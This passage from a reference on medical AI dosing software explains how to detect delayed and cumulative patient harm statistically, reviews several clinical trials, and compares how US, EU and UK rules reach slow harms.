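If each patient has a risk p of an injury, the chance that none of n patients suffers it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the risk at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If none of 300 patients is harmed, researchers can rule out a risk above 1 per cent, but only for the period they observed. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this 3/n shortcut for samples of more than 30, and advises readers of any "no adverse effects" claim to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked.

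If the harm appears after a year and the researchers lose touch with a third of their patients before then, they must enrol 450 to have 300 under observation at one year. They must also keep the trial open long enough. If the 450 patients enrol evenly over twelve months and the trial closes six months after enrolment ends, only the first 225 can be followed for a full year. After a third of those are lost, 150 remain, and the upper bound doubles to 2 per cent.

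Enrolling extra patients doesn't help if the injury itself causes patients to be lost to follow-up. If 10 per cent of the 150 missing patients in the longer trial had suffered the injury and gone to another hospital, the trial would have recorded no injuries when the true total was 15 in 450 patients, or 3.3 per cent.

The rule of three also works poorly for injuries that often have other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients who received an inhaled painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the researchers could have ruled out a risk above 2.4 per 1,000. But they expected about 16 cases even without the drug, so they added comparison groups. A sepsis trial also needs a comparison group, because sepsis itself often causes kidney failure.

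For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference between two groups, each group needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

patients, where p₁ and p₂ are the risks without and with the software.

| Aim | Patients observed until the harm appears | Patients to enrol if a third are lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out a risk above 1%, if no injuries occur | 300 | 450 |
| Rule out a risk above 0.1%, if no injuries occur | 3,000 | 4,500 |
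| Detect a rise from 1% to 2%, both groups together | 4,630 | 6,950 |

The last row is for a trial that randomises individual patients. Doctors who have learned from the software may also treat patients in the control group differently, so researchers sometimes randomise whole hospitals instead. Patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, which multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per hospital and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 patients per hospital and a correlation of 0.01, the trial needs almost twice as many patients.

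Long follow-up also can't make up for short treatment. A trial that gives five days of advice and follows patients for ten years could find a delayed injury from those five days, but not damage that takes six months of treatment to build up. Even in a long trial, few patients may reach a high cumulative dose. If 50 of 1,000 patients pass 400 mg/m² of doxorubicin and none develops heart failure, the upper bound on the risk for those 50 is 6 per cent, so the trial could not rule out the known risk at that dose, which is about 5 per cent.

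### What the trials have followed

Most research on AI dosing of drugs with narrow safety margins is retrospective and lacks meaningful clinical outcomes, according to *Can artificial intelligence improve precision dosing?*. The table covers six trials that did treat patients and compares each trial with the late harms most relevant to it.

| Trial | Patients | Time on the software's advice | Follow-up | Late harm to look for | When it appears |
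|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin, reinforcement learning, 2023 | 16, no comparison group | 5 days | 5 days | Eye and kidney damage from poor glucose control | Years |
| Insulin, machine learning, 2025 | 149, randomised | 5 days | 5 days | The same | Years |
| Tacrolimus after liver transplant, 2025 | 62, randomised | Until discharge, at a median of 10 days | 1 year | Chronic kidney disease | Months to years |
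| Anaemia drugs in dialysis, 2024 | 96, randomised | 26 weeks | 26 weeks | Stroke and blood clots | Months to years |
| Warfarin, 2026 | 400, not randomised | At least 3 months | At least 3 months | Serious bleeding or clots | Any time during treatment, often lifelong |
| Language model in primary care, 2026 | 9,691, randomised by clinician | One visit | 14 days | Prescribing cascades | Weeks to months |

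*Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, the 2023 insulin trial, is a good model of how to introduce a system to patients in stages. The system was trained on the records of 12,981 hospital patients. Experts then compared its doses with doctors' doses for 85 past patients, and endocrinologists judged its advice at the bedside for another 20. It guided the treatment of 16 patients only after these checks. None had a severe episode of low glucose, but with so few patients the exact upper bound on the rate of such episodes is 17 per cent.

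In the larger trial, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, none of the 75 patients assigned to the software had a severe episode either, which lowers the bound to 4 per cent. Insulin causes low glucose within hours, so five days is long enough to see this harm, but 75 patients are too few to detect a rare harm.

Other insulin trials have lasted longer, but their design often makes late harm hard to detect. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* found seven randomised trials, none of which reported an increase in severe low glucose. Five were crossover trials, in which each patient tries both treatments in turn, for at most 12 weeks each. Nobody can tell which treatment caused an injury that appears six months later.

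Tacrolimus, which stops the body from rejecting a transplanted organ, can damage the kidneys and nerves. Khong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Tacrolimus dosing in liver transplant recipients using phenotypic personalized medicine*, tested a simple dosing algorithm:

next dose = present dose × (target blood level/measured blood level).

A patient whose level is 6 on a dose of 4 milligrams, and whose target is 9, would receive 6 milligrams. Levels were far from the target on 24 per cent of days with the algorithm and 38 per cent with doctors' usual dosing. No patient died or lost the transplant within a year, but only 27 patients on the algorithm were analysed, so the upper bound on their one-year risk of either outcome is about 11 per cent.

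The algorithm also raised the average blood level of tacrolimus from 7.6 to 8.4 nanograms per millilitre, mainly because it underdosed patients less often. Ten days at the higher level probably has little effect on the kidneys, but years might have more. *Renal histopathological lesions after liver transplantation* reports that 8 per cent of liver recipients develop chronic kidney disease within one year and 18 per cent within five, though tacrolimus and related drugs are not the only cause. A planned trial of AI dosing for tacrolimus explicitly aims to preserve kidney function, according to *From prediction to practice*.

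In dialysis, doctors treat anaemia with drugs that make the body produce more red blood cells. High doses are associated with stroke, clots and death, as *Usage of the Anemia Control Model Is Associated with Reduced Hospitalization Risk* notes. In *Effects of Individualized Anemia Therapy on Hemoglobin Stability*, Fuertinger, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that software kept patients in the target range more often (47 versus 38 per cent of measurements) while using about a quarter less of the drug. Fourteen patients in the software group and 15 in the other group had serious adverse events.

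Using less drug could well reduce strokes, but this trial was far too small to show it. TREAT, a 2009 trial, enrolled 4,038 patients with diabetes and kidney disease who were not on dialysis. Over a median of 29 months, 5.0 per cent of those on one such drug had a stroke, compared with 2.6 per cent of those on placebo. At those rates, 49 patients followed for 26 weeks would be expected to have 0.5 strokes on the drug and 0.3 without it.

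*AI-WAR* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported adverse events in 13.5 per cent of patients whose doctors used warfarin software and 28.5 per cent of those treated as usual. Patients chose their own group, and the software also reminded them to have blood tests, so better dosing may not explain the difference. The paper gives a yearly rate of major bleeding on warfarin of between 0.4 and 7.2 per cent. At those rates, a group of 200 patients would have an average of between 0.2 and 3.6 major bleeds in three months.

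The largest trial tested a language model that advised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, found that treatment failed within 14 days in 2.2 per cent of patients with the model and 2.0 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the model, but chance could explain this. The researchers lost touch with 61 patients in the model's group and 29 in the other, an imbalance that could matter because each group had only about 100 treatment failures. The paper cites an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions.

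In the dialysis and Kenyan trials, reviewers judged that the software had caused none of the serious adverse events. This kind of review can identify a single wrong dose, but it is much less reliable for a stroke after months of slightly high doses, because nothing in the patient's record distinguishes that stroke from any other. Comparing the trial groups is better evidence about cumulative harm than reviewing each event individually.

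### Linking advice to later outcomes

Even a large trial will miss some late harms, so a hospital has to keep checking for them after the system's release. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire AI in routine use.

The hospital needs a permanent record of every recommendation, including the software version, the patient data and running total it used, the dose it recommended, the dose the doctor ordered and the dose the patient received. The hospital can then link these records to later test results, admissions elsewhere and death records. The hospital also has to log what each clinician actually saw. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the model.

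Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with patients whose doctors overrode it could make the advice seem safer than it is, because doctors may override it when a patient looks frail. There may also be too few overrides to compare. Doctors adopted 752 of 760 recommendations in the 2025 insulin trial and all 223 in the tacrolimus trial.

A better approach is to define whole dosing strategies in advance and compare them as a trial would. *Evaluating Darbepoetin Treatment Strategies for Managing Anaemia in Haemodialysis Patients* did this with the records of 8,628 British dialysis patients, using the clone-censor-weight method described earlier. Each strategy had a target range for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, and fixed rules for changing the dose. Over eight months, the death rate was an estimated 20 per cent higher with the highest target than with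 the lowest, but the confidence interval ran from 6 per cent lower to 54 per cent higher. Fewer patients stayed on the highest target, which made that estimate less precise.

A hospital could compare "follow the software for eight months" with "follow the old protocol for eight months" in the same way. The comparison would still depend on the records containing the reasons for each dose, and it would need longer follow-up to detect harms that take years to appear.

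### Deaths and other competing events

A competing event prevents the injury from happening or being seen. Death is the most important. In the dialysis trial, 15 patients withdrew, including four because they died and three because they received a kidney transplant, which ends dialysis and often the need for the drug.

In the earlier example of two policies with 1,000 patients each, 400 patients died under the first and 200 under the second. Under each policy, 1 per cent of the survivors lost their hearing, which made six cases under the first and eight under the second.

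A common method of analysis treats patients who die as if they had merely left the study. It gives a risk of 1 per cent under both policies, which is the risk if nobody died of anything else. The cumulative incidence is the share of all patients who actually suffer the injury:

cumulative incidence = S₀h₁ + S₁h₂ + S₂h₃ + …,

where each S is the share of patients still alive and uninjured when a period begins and each h is the fraction of them who suffer the injury during it. This gives 0.6 per cent for the first policy and 0.8 per cent for the second. A hospital needs the cumulative incidence to plan care for injured patients. To judge whether one policy makes the injury more likely, it should also look at the rate among survivors.

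Equal rates of late harm among survivors don't prove that two policies are equally toxic. If one policy saved frail patients who would otherwise have died, its survivors would be more vulnerable to begin with, so that policy could be less toxic even though the rates are equal.

### Several versions and several prescribers

Software can change faster than late harm appears. *From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis in which 44.9 per cent of AI devices for radiology had received version updates. Suppose a dosing system is updated every three months, and 300 patients start treatment on each version. If the hospital loses touch with 100 of them and the other 200 are unharmed after a year, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate of harm over that year is about 1.5 per cent. By then, four newer versions will have been released, and anyone still in treatment will have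 moved through them.

A harmful course of treatment can also span a software update without either version breaking its own rules. In a hypothetical system that limits gentamicin to seven days, version 1 counts all recent days of treatment, but version 2 counts only from its installation, on the patient's sixth day of treatment. Version 2 allows five more days, and four different doctors approve them. The patient receives ten days of gentamicin, although each version logged only five, and three weeks later she has lost some of her hearing.

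Investigators can replay the case by running each version of the system on the patient's full history. Version 1 would have stopped the drug after day seven, so the update led to the last three days of treatment. Investigators can also ask whether the doctor would have stopped the drug on day eight if shown a correct total. The replay can show which change led to the extra treatment, but it can't prove that those three days caused the hearing loss, since seven days of gentamicin can also cause it.

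To estimate the effect of each version across many patients, researchers could fit a model such as

log risk = β₀ + β₁e₁ + β₂e₂ + … + βₖeₖ,

where each e is the amount of treatment a patient received on one version's advice. If every hospital updates on the same day, any other change at that time, such as a new blood test, will look like an effect of the software. Releasing the update to hospitals in random order helps to separate the two. It is still hard to separate versions that nearly all patients used one after the other, so it makes sense to combine versions whose dosing rules are the same.

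The Kenyan trial randomised clinicians, and 306 visits involved more than one clinician even though the trial followed patients for only two weeks. Over a year of chemotherapy, a patient might see several doctors who use the software and several who don't. A trial of cumulative harm should therefore randomise patients or whole hospitals, so that each patient stays in one group throughout treatment.

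### Why malfunction reports miss cumulative harm

The American regulator collects reports of problems with medical devices in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* questions how well it captures the problems typical of AI. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, in which 16 per cent described actual harm and 4 per cent a near miss. These percentages can't show how often patients come to harm, because nobody knows how many patients the devices affected or how many injuries went unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance for drugs warns against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is.

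Late harm is especially likely to go unreported. Someone has to notice the injury, suspect the software and file a report, but in the gentamicin case the software did not crash or display an error. The doctor who finds the hearing loss may never have used the software. If she reports anything, she will probably report a side effect of gentamicin, and her report will go to a separate database for drugs.

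Studies of the database can also stop too early. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* covered devices approved and reports published up to 31 August 2024. A device approved that summer had only weeks to accumulate reports, so a lack of reports would be no evidence about injuries that take a year to appear.

Whatever the law requires, a hospital's own report form could ask for the whole period of treatment, every software version used and the total dose, instead of the date of one malfunction. The hospital could also search its records for late injuries without waiting for a report, for example by looking for later hearing tests in the records of every patient who received gentamicin for more than seven days.

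## What regulators require

In the United States, a manufacturer has to report injuries to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only if its software is legally a medical device, and much software that recommends treatment is not. The FDA applies four tests from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 to clinical decision support (CDS), the regulators' term for software that helps a health professional decide about a patient's care. Software that passes all four is not a device, so its maker can sell it without the FDA's permission.

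The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, explains how the agency currently interprets the tests. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate.

### The four tests

| Test | What the software must do | How the FDA reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Avoid analysing medical images, or signals and patterns from sensors and test instruments | Repeated readings from a sensor are a pattern; a single laboratory result is not |
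| Information | Work from medical information | Symptoms, test results, guidelines, drug labels and published studies all count |
| Recommendation | Support or advise a health professional | A list of options passes; a specific directive, or advice to a patient, fails |
| Review | Let the professional check the basis of the advice | Software for urgent decisions fails, because nobody has time to check |

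The inputs test depends on how often someone takes a measurement. A glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern. Software is therefore a device if it checks a glucose monitor's output every 30 minutes for signs of low glucose, or if it analyses hourly oxygen and heart rate readings. Five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor are enough to make a pattern. The FDA accepts that single and continuous measurements lie on a spectrum, and it gives examples instead of a cut-off.

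A running total of doxorubicin or of days on gentamicin comes from treatment records, so adding one should not by itself make software a regulated medical device, but adding a stream of oxygen readings probably would. A maker who wanted to avoid regulation would therefore have a reason to leave out those readings, which give an early warning of fluid overload.

In January 2026, the FDA relaxed how it applies the recommendation test. Software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the test. But if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software passes the other tests, the FDA now exercises "enforcement discretion", meaning it considers the software a device but does not intend to enforce the rules.

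The table shows how the FDA classifies some of its own examples. Those in the first three rows must also pass the review test.

| Software | Status |
|---|---|
| Alerts about drug interactions and allergies | Not a device |
| Several options for intravenous fluid, based on a hospital patient's daily blood tests | Not a device |
| A ranked list of approved chemotherapy drugs, with the studies behind the ranking | Not a device |
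| Risk of death and complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Enforcement discretion |
| Risk of a future cardiovascular event, from blood pressure, smoking and similar information | Enforcement discretion |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, from the same information | Regulated |
| An alarm for sepsis or stroke | Regulated |
| An insulin dose calculator for patients | Regulated |

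The AI Clinician would almost certainly be a regulated device if anyone sold it, because it recommends a specific dose for a patient who may need it immediately. A language model for doctors could fall outside the rules. At a public briefing in March 2026, which the FDA published as *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that a large language model may pass the review test if a professional can check the basis of its advice. A model that cites good sources might pass even if it has no record of what the patient received last month.

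### Does the line follow urgency?

One criticism of this approach is that it regulates urgent decisions and so misses slow harms, and several of the FDA's examples support this. The FDA regulates a prediction for the next 24 hours but not one for later years, even when both use the same cardiovascular information. Software that chooses a care pathway for chronic back pain falls under enforcement discretion, but the same software for acute back pain after an injury does not.

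The FDA regulates software that plans radiation therapy, which is known to cause late injuries, because the software analyses medical images. It also describes a tool that ranks treatments for depression, where the choice is not urgent. The tool is still a device because it doesn't give the doctor the full studies or identify those that best match the patient. A tool that suggests follow-up after a routine mammogram is a device for similar reasons. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases but doesn't tell doctors which parts of the record it uses or which factors most influenced its advice.

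At the March briefing, the FDA official said that software can sometimes pass the review test even when it warns of harm within 24 hours. Use in intensive care does not by itself make software a device. The outcome depends on whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation.

The FDA considers how long the doctor has to decide, not how long the injury takes to appear. Doctors in the starch trials had to choose a fluid quickly, so software that told them which one to give would be regulated, even though the extra deaths appeared over 90 days. An oncologist may have a week to decide on a ninth dose of doxorubicin, so software that ranks her options could escape regulation, even though the heart failure the drug can cause might be fatal. The criticism is generally right, since long-term treatment usually leaves time to think, but software is not exempt merely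 because the harm is delayed.

There is a good case for the FDA's approach. Congress asked whether a professional can independently review the advice, and time affects that. The agency notes that automation bias gets worse when people must act urgently, whereas a doctor with a week to decide can consult a pharmacist or look up an old dose. Tighter rules could also delay the tools that help most with slow harms, such as an alert for a lifetime dose, and a review before sale would rarely reveal an injury that takes ten years to appear. As a further safeguard, the law lets the health secretary bring excluded software back under the device rules, after notice and comment, if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

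A doctor can review the basis of every recommendation and still miss the cumulative amount a patient has received. In the FDA's fluid example, the software reads a basic metabolic panel, a set of blood tests for salts, glucose and kidney function. The panel doesn't show how many litres the patient has retained. Software that suggested a reasonable fluid each morning for a week could pass all four tests while the patient became overloaded with fluid. The chemotherapy example is better, because the software also displays the warnings on each drug's label. For doxorubicin, these include a warning about the lifetime dose, but the doctor would have to work out the patient's total herself.

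The FDA could close much of this gap without new legislation. It already recommends that software use inputs that "do not omit material information" and that the software tell the doctor when expected data are missing. An earlier 240 mg/m² of doxorubicin is clearly material to the next dose. On that reading, software that recommends chemotherapy but ignores the earlier treatment would fail the review test and count as a device. None of the agency's examples applies the test this way, so adding one would be simple and useful.

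### What insulin controllers must show

Once software counts as a device, the requirements depend on its type. The most detailed American rules for repeated dosing cover controllers that calculate insulin doses and send them to a pump. The FDA created a category for these controllers in December 2019, when it authorised Control-IQ. It placed them in the middle of its three risk classes and set "special controls", requirements written for one type of device.

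Manufacturers must provide clinical data collected in realistic conditions from the kinds of patients who will use the controller. They must also show that users can operate it safely and specify which sensors and pumps can connect to it. When the FDA considers it necessary, manufacturers must also collect data after the controller goes on sale to confirm that it is safe in everyday use and to look for rare adverse events.

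Two of the controls directly concern harm that builds up. The controller must keep treatment safe when it loses contact with the pump. For example, the connection may drop after the controller orders 2 units of insulin but before the pump confirms delivery. If the controller treats the dose as undelivered and repeats the order, the patient may get 4 units. If it counts the dose as delivered when the pump never delivered it, her glucose will rise. The manufacturer must test such interruptions and show that the system handles and records them properly.

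The controller must also keep a record of every command, the pump's confirmations, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections. An investigator can use this record to reconstruct a whole night of small doses.

The special controls don't prescribe a way to calculate insulin on board or set a minimum length of follow-up. That is reasonable for low blood glucose, but the controls address kidney and eye damage only through glucose as a surrogate.

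### Closed loops and software that changes

The FDA issued guidance in 2023 on closed-loop devices, which measure something in the patient's body and adjust treatment automatically. One example is a machine that gives fluid or a vasopressor according to blood pressure. The agency recommends that manufacturers test how the controller handles delayed responses and differences between patients, and provide a safe fallback if a sensor fails. It also advises them to consider whether staff will become less attentive once the machine takes over.

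These tests work well for harm that shows up in the measurement the device controls, such as blood pressure overshooting its target. A controller that keeps blood pressure on target by giving six litres of fluid may still pass, unless the manufacturer has listed fluid overload as a separate hazard and tested the total volume given.

Regulators also have to deal with software that changes after approval. A manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will test them and what effects it expects. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the first plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress gave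 the agency explicit authority for them.

The FDA asks manufacturers to consider the combined effect of the changes in a plan, but these are changes between versions of the software, not successive doses. In the earlier hypothetical case, an updated system no longer accounted for a patient's first days of gentamicin. The FDA's request would have helped there only if the manufacturer had thought to test the update on patients in the middle of treatment.

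In January 2025, the agency also published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their working lives. The guidance covers monitoring after release because AI can become less accurate over time, which can affect patients' outcomes, according to Michelle Tarver, the director of the FDA's device centre, quoted in the trade publication MedTech Dive. In September 2025, the FDA asked for advice on how to measure performance in everyday use. Its questions covered data sources, monitoring tools and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025).

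Monitoring accuracy may not reveal delayed harm. A dosing policy that slowly damages the kidneys may be as accurate in its third year as it was when it was approved, so the manufacturer has to track patients' health as well as the software's accuracy.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

In an August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA began to consider separate policies for generative AI, which includes the language models that now answer many doctors' questions about treatment. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no rules. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way.

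The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. The first is autonomy, meaning how far the software directs or takes action by itself. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the four levels of autonomy.

| Level of autonomy | Example |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | A risk score for a future cardiovascular event |
| Gives information that directs action | Strong advice to seek emergency care |
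| Acts under a professional's supervision | Starting a set of orders that a doctor oversees |
| Acts with full autonomy | Prescribing a drug without a doctor |

The other axis is the harm that could result from relying on an incorrect output. Prescribing an antibiotic for a confirmed strep throat would therefore rank below starting a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke, even with the same supervision. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares this with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which considers how likely and how severe a harm is. Greater autonomy leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake, so it makes harm more likely.

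Neither axis measures how long the harm takes to appear or whether it depends on earlier outputs. The consequences axis measures the effects of an incorrect output, but cumulative toxicity can come from a series of outputs that each looked correct. A reviewer would probably give a single dose of gentamicin a low score on the grid. The reviewer should instead score the longest course that the software could recommend.

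The paper comes closest to addressing sequences of recommendations when it discusses conversations. A chatbot may begin with general information and become more directive as it continues. The FDA is considering whether to assess risk over whole realistic conversations, and whether a "talk to your doctor" disclaimer makes the advice any less directive. Assessing whole conversations is an advance on judging one answer at a time, and the same reasoning supports assessing risk across repeated conversations, such as those of a patient who returns every week for six months.

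The FDA suggests an approach to testing before sale that is modelled on how doctors qualify. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two parts. Benchmark tests, which resemble professional exams, would cover knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour. Clinical confirmation would then test the device on real patients' information, which might come from old records, a silent trial (which the paper calls "shadow deployment") or a study in which the device affects care. The agency does not think every device would need such a study.

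The most important question for late harm is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for better monitoring afterwards. A sensible argument for this is that few trials before approval could detect an injury that takes years to appear. But it works only if the monitoring lasts long enough and can detect the injury. The monitoring proposed in the paper includes repeating the benchmarks, having clinicians review samples of real use, and checking for worsening performance. If an injury took a year to appear, a device could pass four quarterly benchmarks before the first patient fell ill. Clinicians could also miss the injury if they reviewed only single answers, so they should review whole courses of treatment.

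Lenz doubts the FDA will readily make this trade. The agency has suggested in earlier guidance that data collected after approval can fill gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She also notes that some of the monitoring may require new legal powers.

When a company builds a device on another firm's model, that firm may change the model without the company's involvement. The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes. It also proposes voluntary files in which model developers could give the agency confidential information for device makers to cite. Covington points out that the device maker would still have to evaluate the finished product. For treatment advice, that evaluation should include long patient histories, because a new model might give better advice at a first visit but worse advice at the tenth.

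### The comments, and the guidance to come

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The comments gave conflicting advice. Groups representing health care providers argued that developers should be responsible for safety and performance because they are best placed to evaluate their own products (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). This argument is strongest for cumulative harm because, although a doctor can question one dose, only the developer can test what thousands of patients would receive if their doctors kept following the software. The hospital still has to help, because it holds the records of what happened to those patients.

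The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples, so that manufacturers don't classify similar products differently. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design around the categories instead of reducing risk.

One of the Chamber's requests could make slow harms easier to overlook. It asks for the consequences axis to reflect clinical urgency and any human review between the output and the treatment. The Chamber contrasts a tool that offers information for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. The second is usually riskier, but a tool that encouraged a patient at every appointment to stay on a steroid could do lasting damage even if none of its recommendations were urgent. Scoring urgency and reversibility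 separately would avoid this problem.

The AMA, which represents American doctors, has also called for risk-based oversight. Covington notes that the discussion paper leaves basic questions open, including which generative AI products count as devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require.

The FDA may provide some answers in the next year. On 1 October 2026 it published its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the top priorities include a final version of the lifecycle guidance and a draft on generative AI. The lifecycle guidance was on the FDA's lower-priority list for 2026. These are goals, though, and the agency's earlier work on AI took years to move from a discussion paper to guidance.

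### The European Union

The European Union regulates more of this software and has no general exemption for advice that a doctor can check. In December 2017, its Court of Justice ruled that a program is a medical device if it uses a patient's own data to detect drug interactions, contraindications and excessive doses. The FDA does not regulate this kind of alert.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also classifies decision software by the worst effect that a decision based on it could have. Software that informs treatment is normally in class IIa, the second lowest of four. It moves to class IIb if the decision could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The rule sets no time limit on when the harm must appear. Permanent hearing loss from gentamicin counts as irreversible deterioration whether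 it appears in a day or a month, so software that chooses the length of a course could belong in class III. Closed-loop treatment systems are generally in class III too.

The European approach fits delayed harm better than the American one, but it has drawbacks. An outside body has to assess any device above the lowest class, which takes time and money, and almost any treatment can cause death in some patient. The European Commission proposed changes to the regulation in December 2025, including how it classifies software.

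The regulation requires manufacturers to analyse known and foreseeable hazards and to update the analysis with evidence from use. It does not mention sequences of treatment decisions. But most manufacturers follow ISO 14971, which requires them to consider reasonably foreseeable sequences or combinations of events that could lead to a hazardous situation. Eight doses in a row are a sequence of events, and the hazard is foreseeable if the drug's label warns of it. If a manufacturer had analysed only the risk of a single wrong dose, its analysis would be incomplete, and an assessor could fairly ask about the omission.

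The EU's AI Act will add further duties for high-risk systems, which include AI in any medical device that an outside body has to assess. This covers most treatment recommendation systems. Their duties were due to begin in August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems that the Act lists by use, such as software that triages emergency patients.

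Developers will have to manage foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. The Act requires them to make the people who oversee it aware of automation bias. It also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. A fixed sepsis policy can create a similar loop through the patient, because the fluid it recommends at noon changes the blood pressure it reads at 4 p.m.

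High-risk systems must generate logs automatically, and providers and users must keep them for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Six months would cover most kidney injuries from antibiotics but is far too short for heart failure after doxorubicin, so a hospital would still need the permanent record described earlier.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, based on older European law. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. Under the 2002 rules, much decision software falls into the lowest risk class, which lets manufacturers declare that their own products comply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which enforces the rules, has long planned to move more software into higher classes. In September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in health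 care.

Stronger monitoring requirements took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers must collect evidence about their devices in use, report serious incidents and look for rising trends in less serious ones. Trends are better than individual reports for finding cumulative harm, but detecting them still depends on someone connecting each injury with the software.

The National Health Service in England has two safety standards that come closer to a hospital reviewer's work, one for manufacturers of health IT systems and one for the organisations that install them. Manufacturers and installing organisations must each keep a hazard log and prepare a safety case under the supervision of a qualified clinician. Neither the standards nor the device regulations prescribe an analysis of treatment sequences. But British manufacturers also commonly use ISO 14971, so in practice they have the same duty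 to consider sequences of events. The reviewers' table from earlier in this reference fits naturally in the hazard log, with a named person responsible for each row.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has gone further than most regulators in letting AI act without a doctor. In January 2026, the state announced a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The state agreed to relax some of its own rules for the trial.

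The announced safeguards were sensible. The software could renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs but not write new ones. It could not renew painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. Doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acted alone in that class, and it would refer uncertain cases to a doctor. The company also took out malpractice insurance for the software's decisions.

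If doctors found no mistakes in 250 renewals, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2 per cent by the rule of three. A patient with four renewals a year could then have up to a 4.7 per cent chance of at least one mistake in that year, if the mistakes are independent. The review also tests only whether each renewal looks right when the software makes it, so it can't show what a further year of treatment does.

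Cumulative harm is easiest to miss in renewals, because each one repeats a decision a doctor has already made. In the earlier example of a prescribing cascade, both the amlodipine and the diuretic would match the patient's record and look safe to renew. Software could do better than a busy doctor if it checked why the patient takes each drug and when she last had a blood test. It should be judged against current practice, in which doctors may renew prescriptions after a brief look and some patients run out of drugs they need.

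A state can relax its own rules on prescribing, but not the FDA's rules on devices. The FDA treats software that advises patients as a device, and autonomous prescribing is at the top of the discussion paper's autonomy axis.

### Which requirements reach slow harm

| Requirement | Source | Does it reach cumulative or delayed harm? |
|---|---|---|
| A professional must be able to check the basis of the advice | US law and FDA decision support guidance | Only if the FDA treats earlier doses as material information |
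| Software that analyses repeated sensor readings is a device | US law and FDA decision support guidance | Partly: it covers some early warning signs, but not dose totals |
| Clinical data, safe handling of lost connections and a record of every command | US special controls for insulin controllers | Yes for insulin that builds up over hours; late harm only if the FDA requires longer follow-up |
| Tests of delayed responses, patient variation and sensor failure | US closed-loop guidance | Yes, if the harm shows in the controlled measurement |
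| A plan for future software changes | US law and FDA guidance | Only if the manufacturer tests patients in the middle of treatment |
| Monitoring throughout the device's life | US draft guidance | It can find worsening performance, but may miss harm present from the start |
| Assessment by autonomy and consequence | FDA discussion paper, with no legal force | Possibly within a conversation; it has no measure of delay |
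| A risk class based on the worst effect of a decision | EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes, however late an irreversible injury appears |
| Analysis of foreseeable sequences of events | ISO 14971, widely used in the US, EU and UK | Yes in principle, though it does not name sequences of doses |
| Lifelong risk management, and logs for at least six months | EU AI Act, from 2 August 2028 for medical devices | Partly; the minimum log period is too short for many late injuries |
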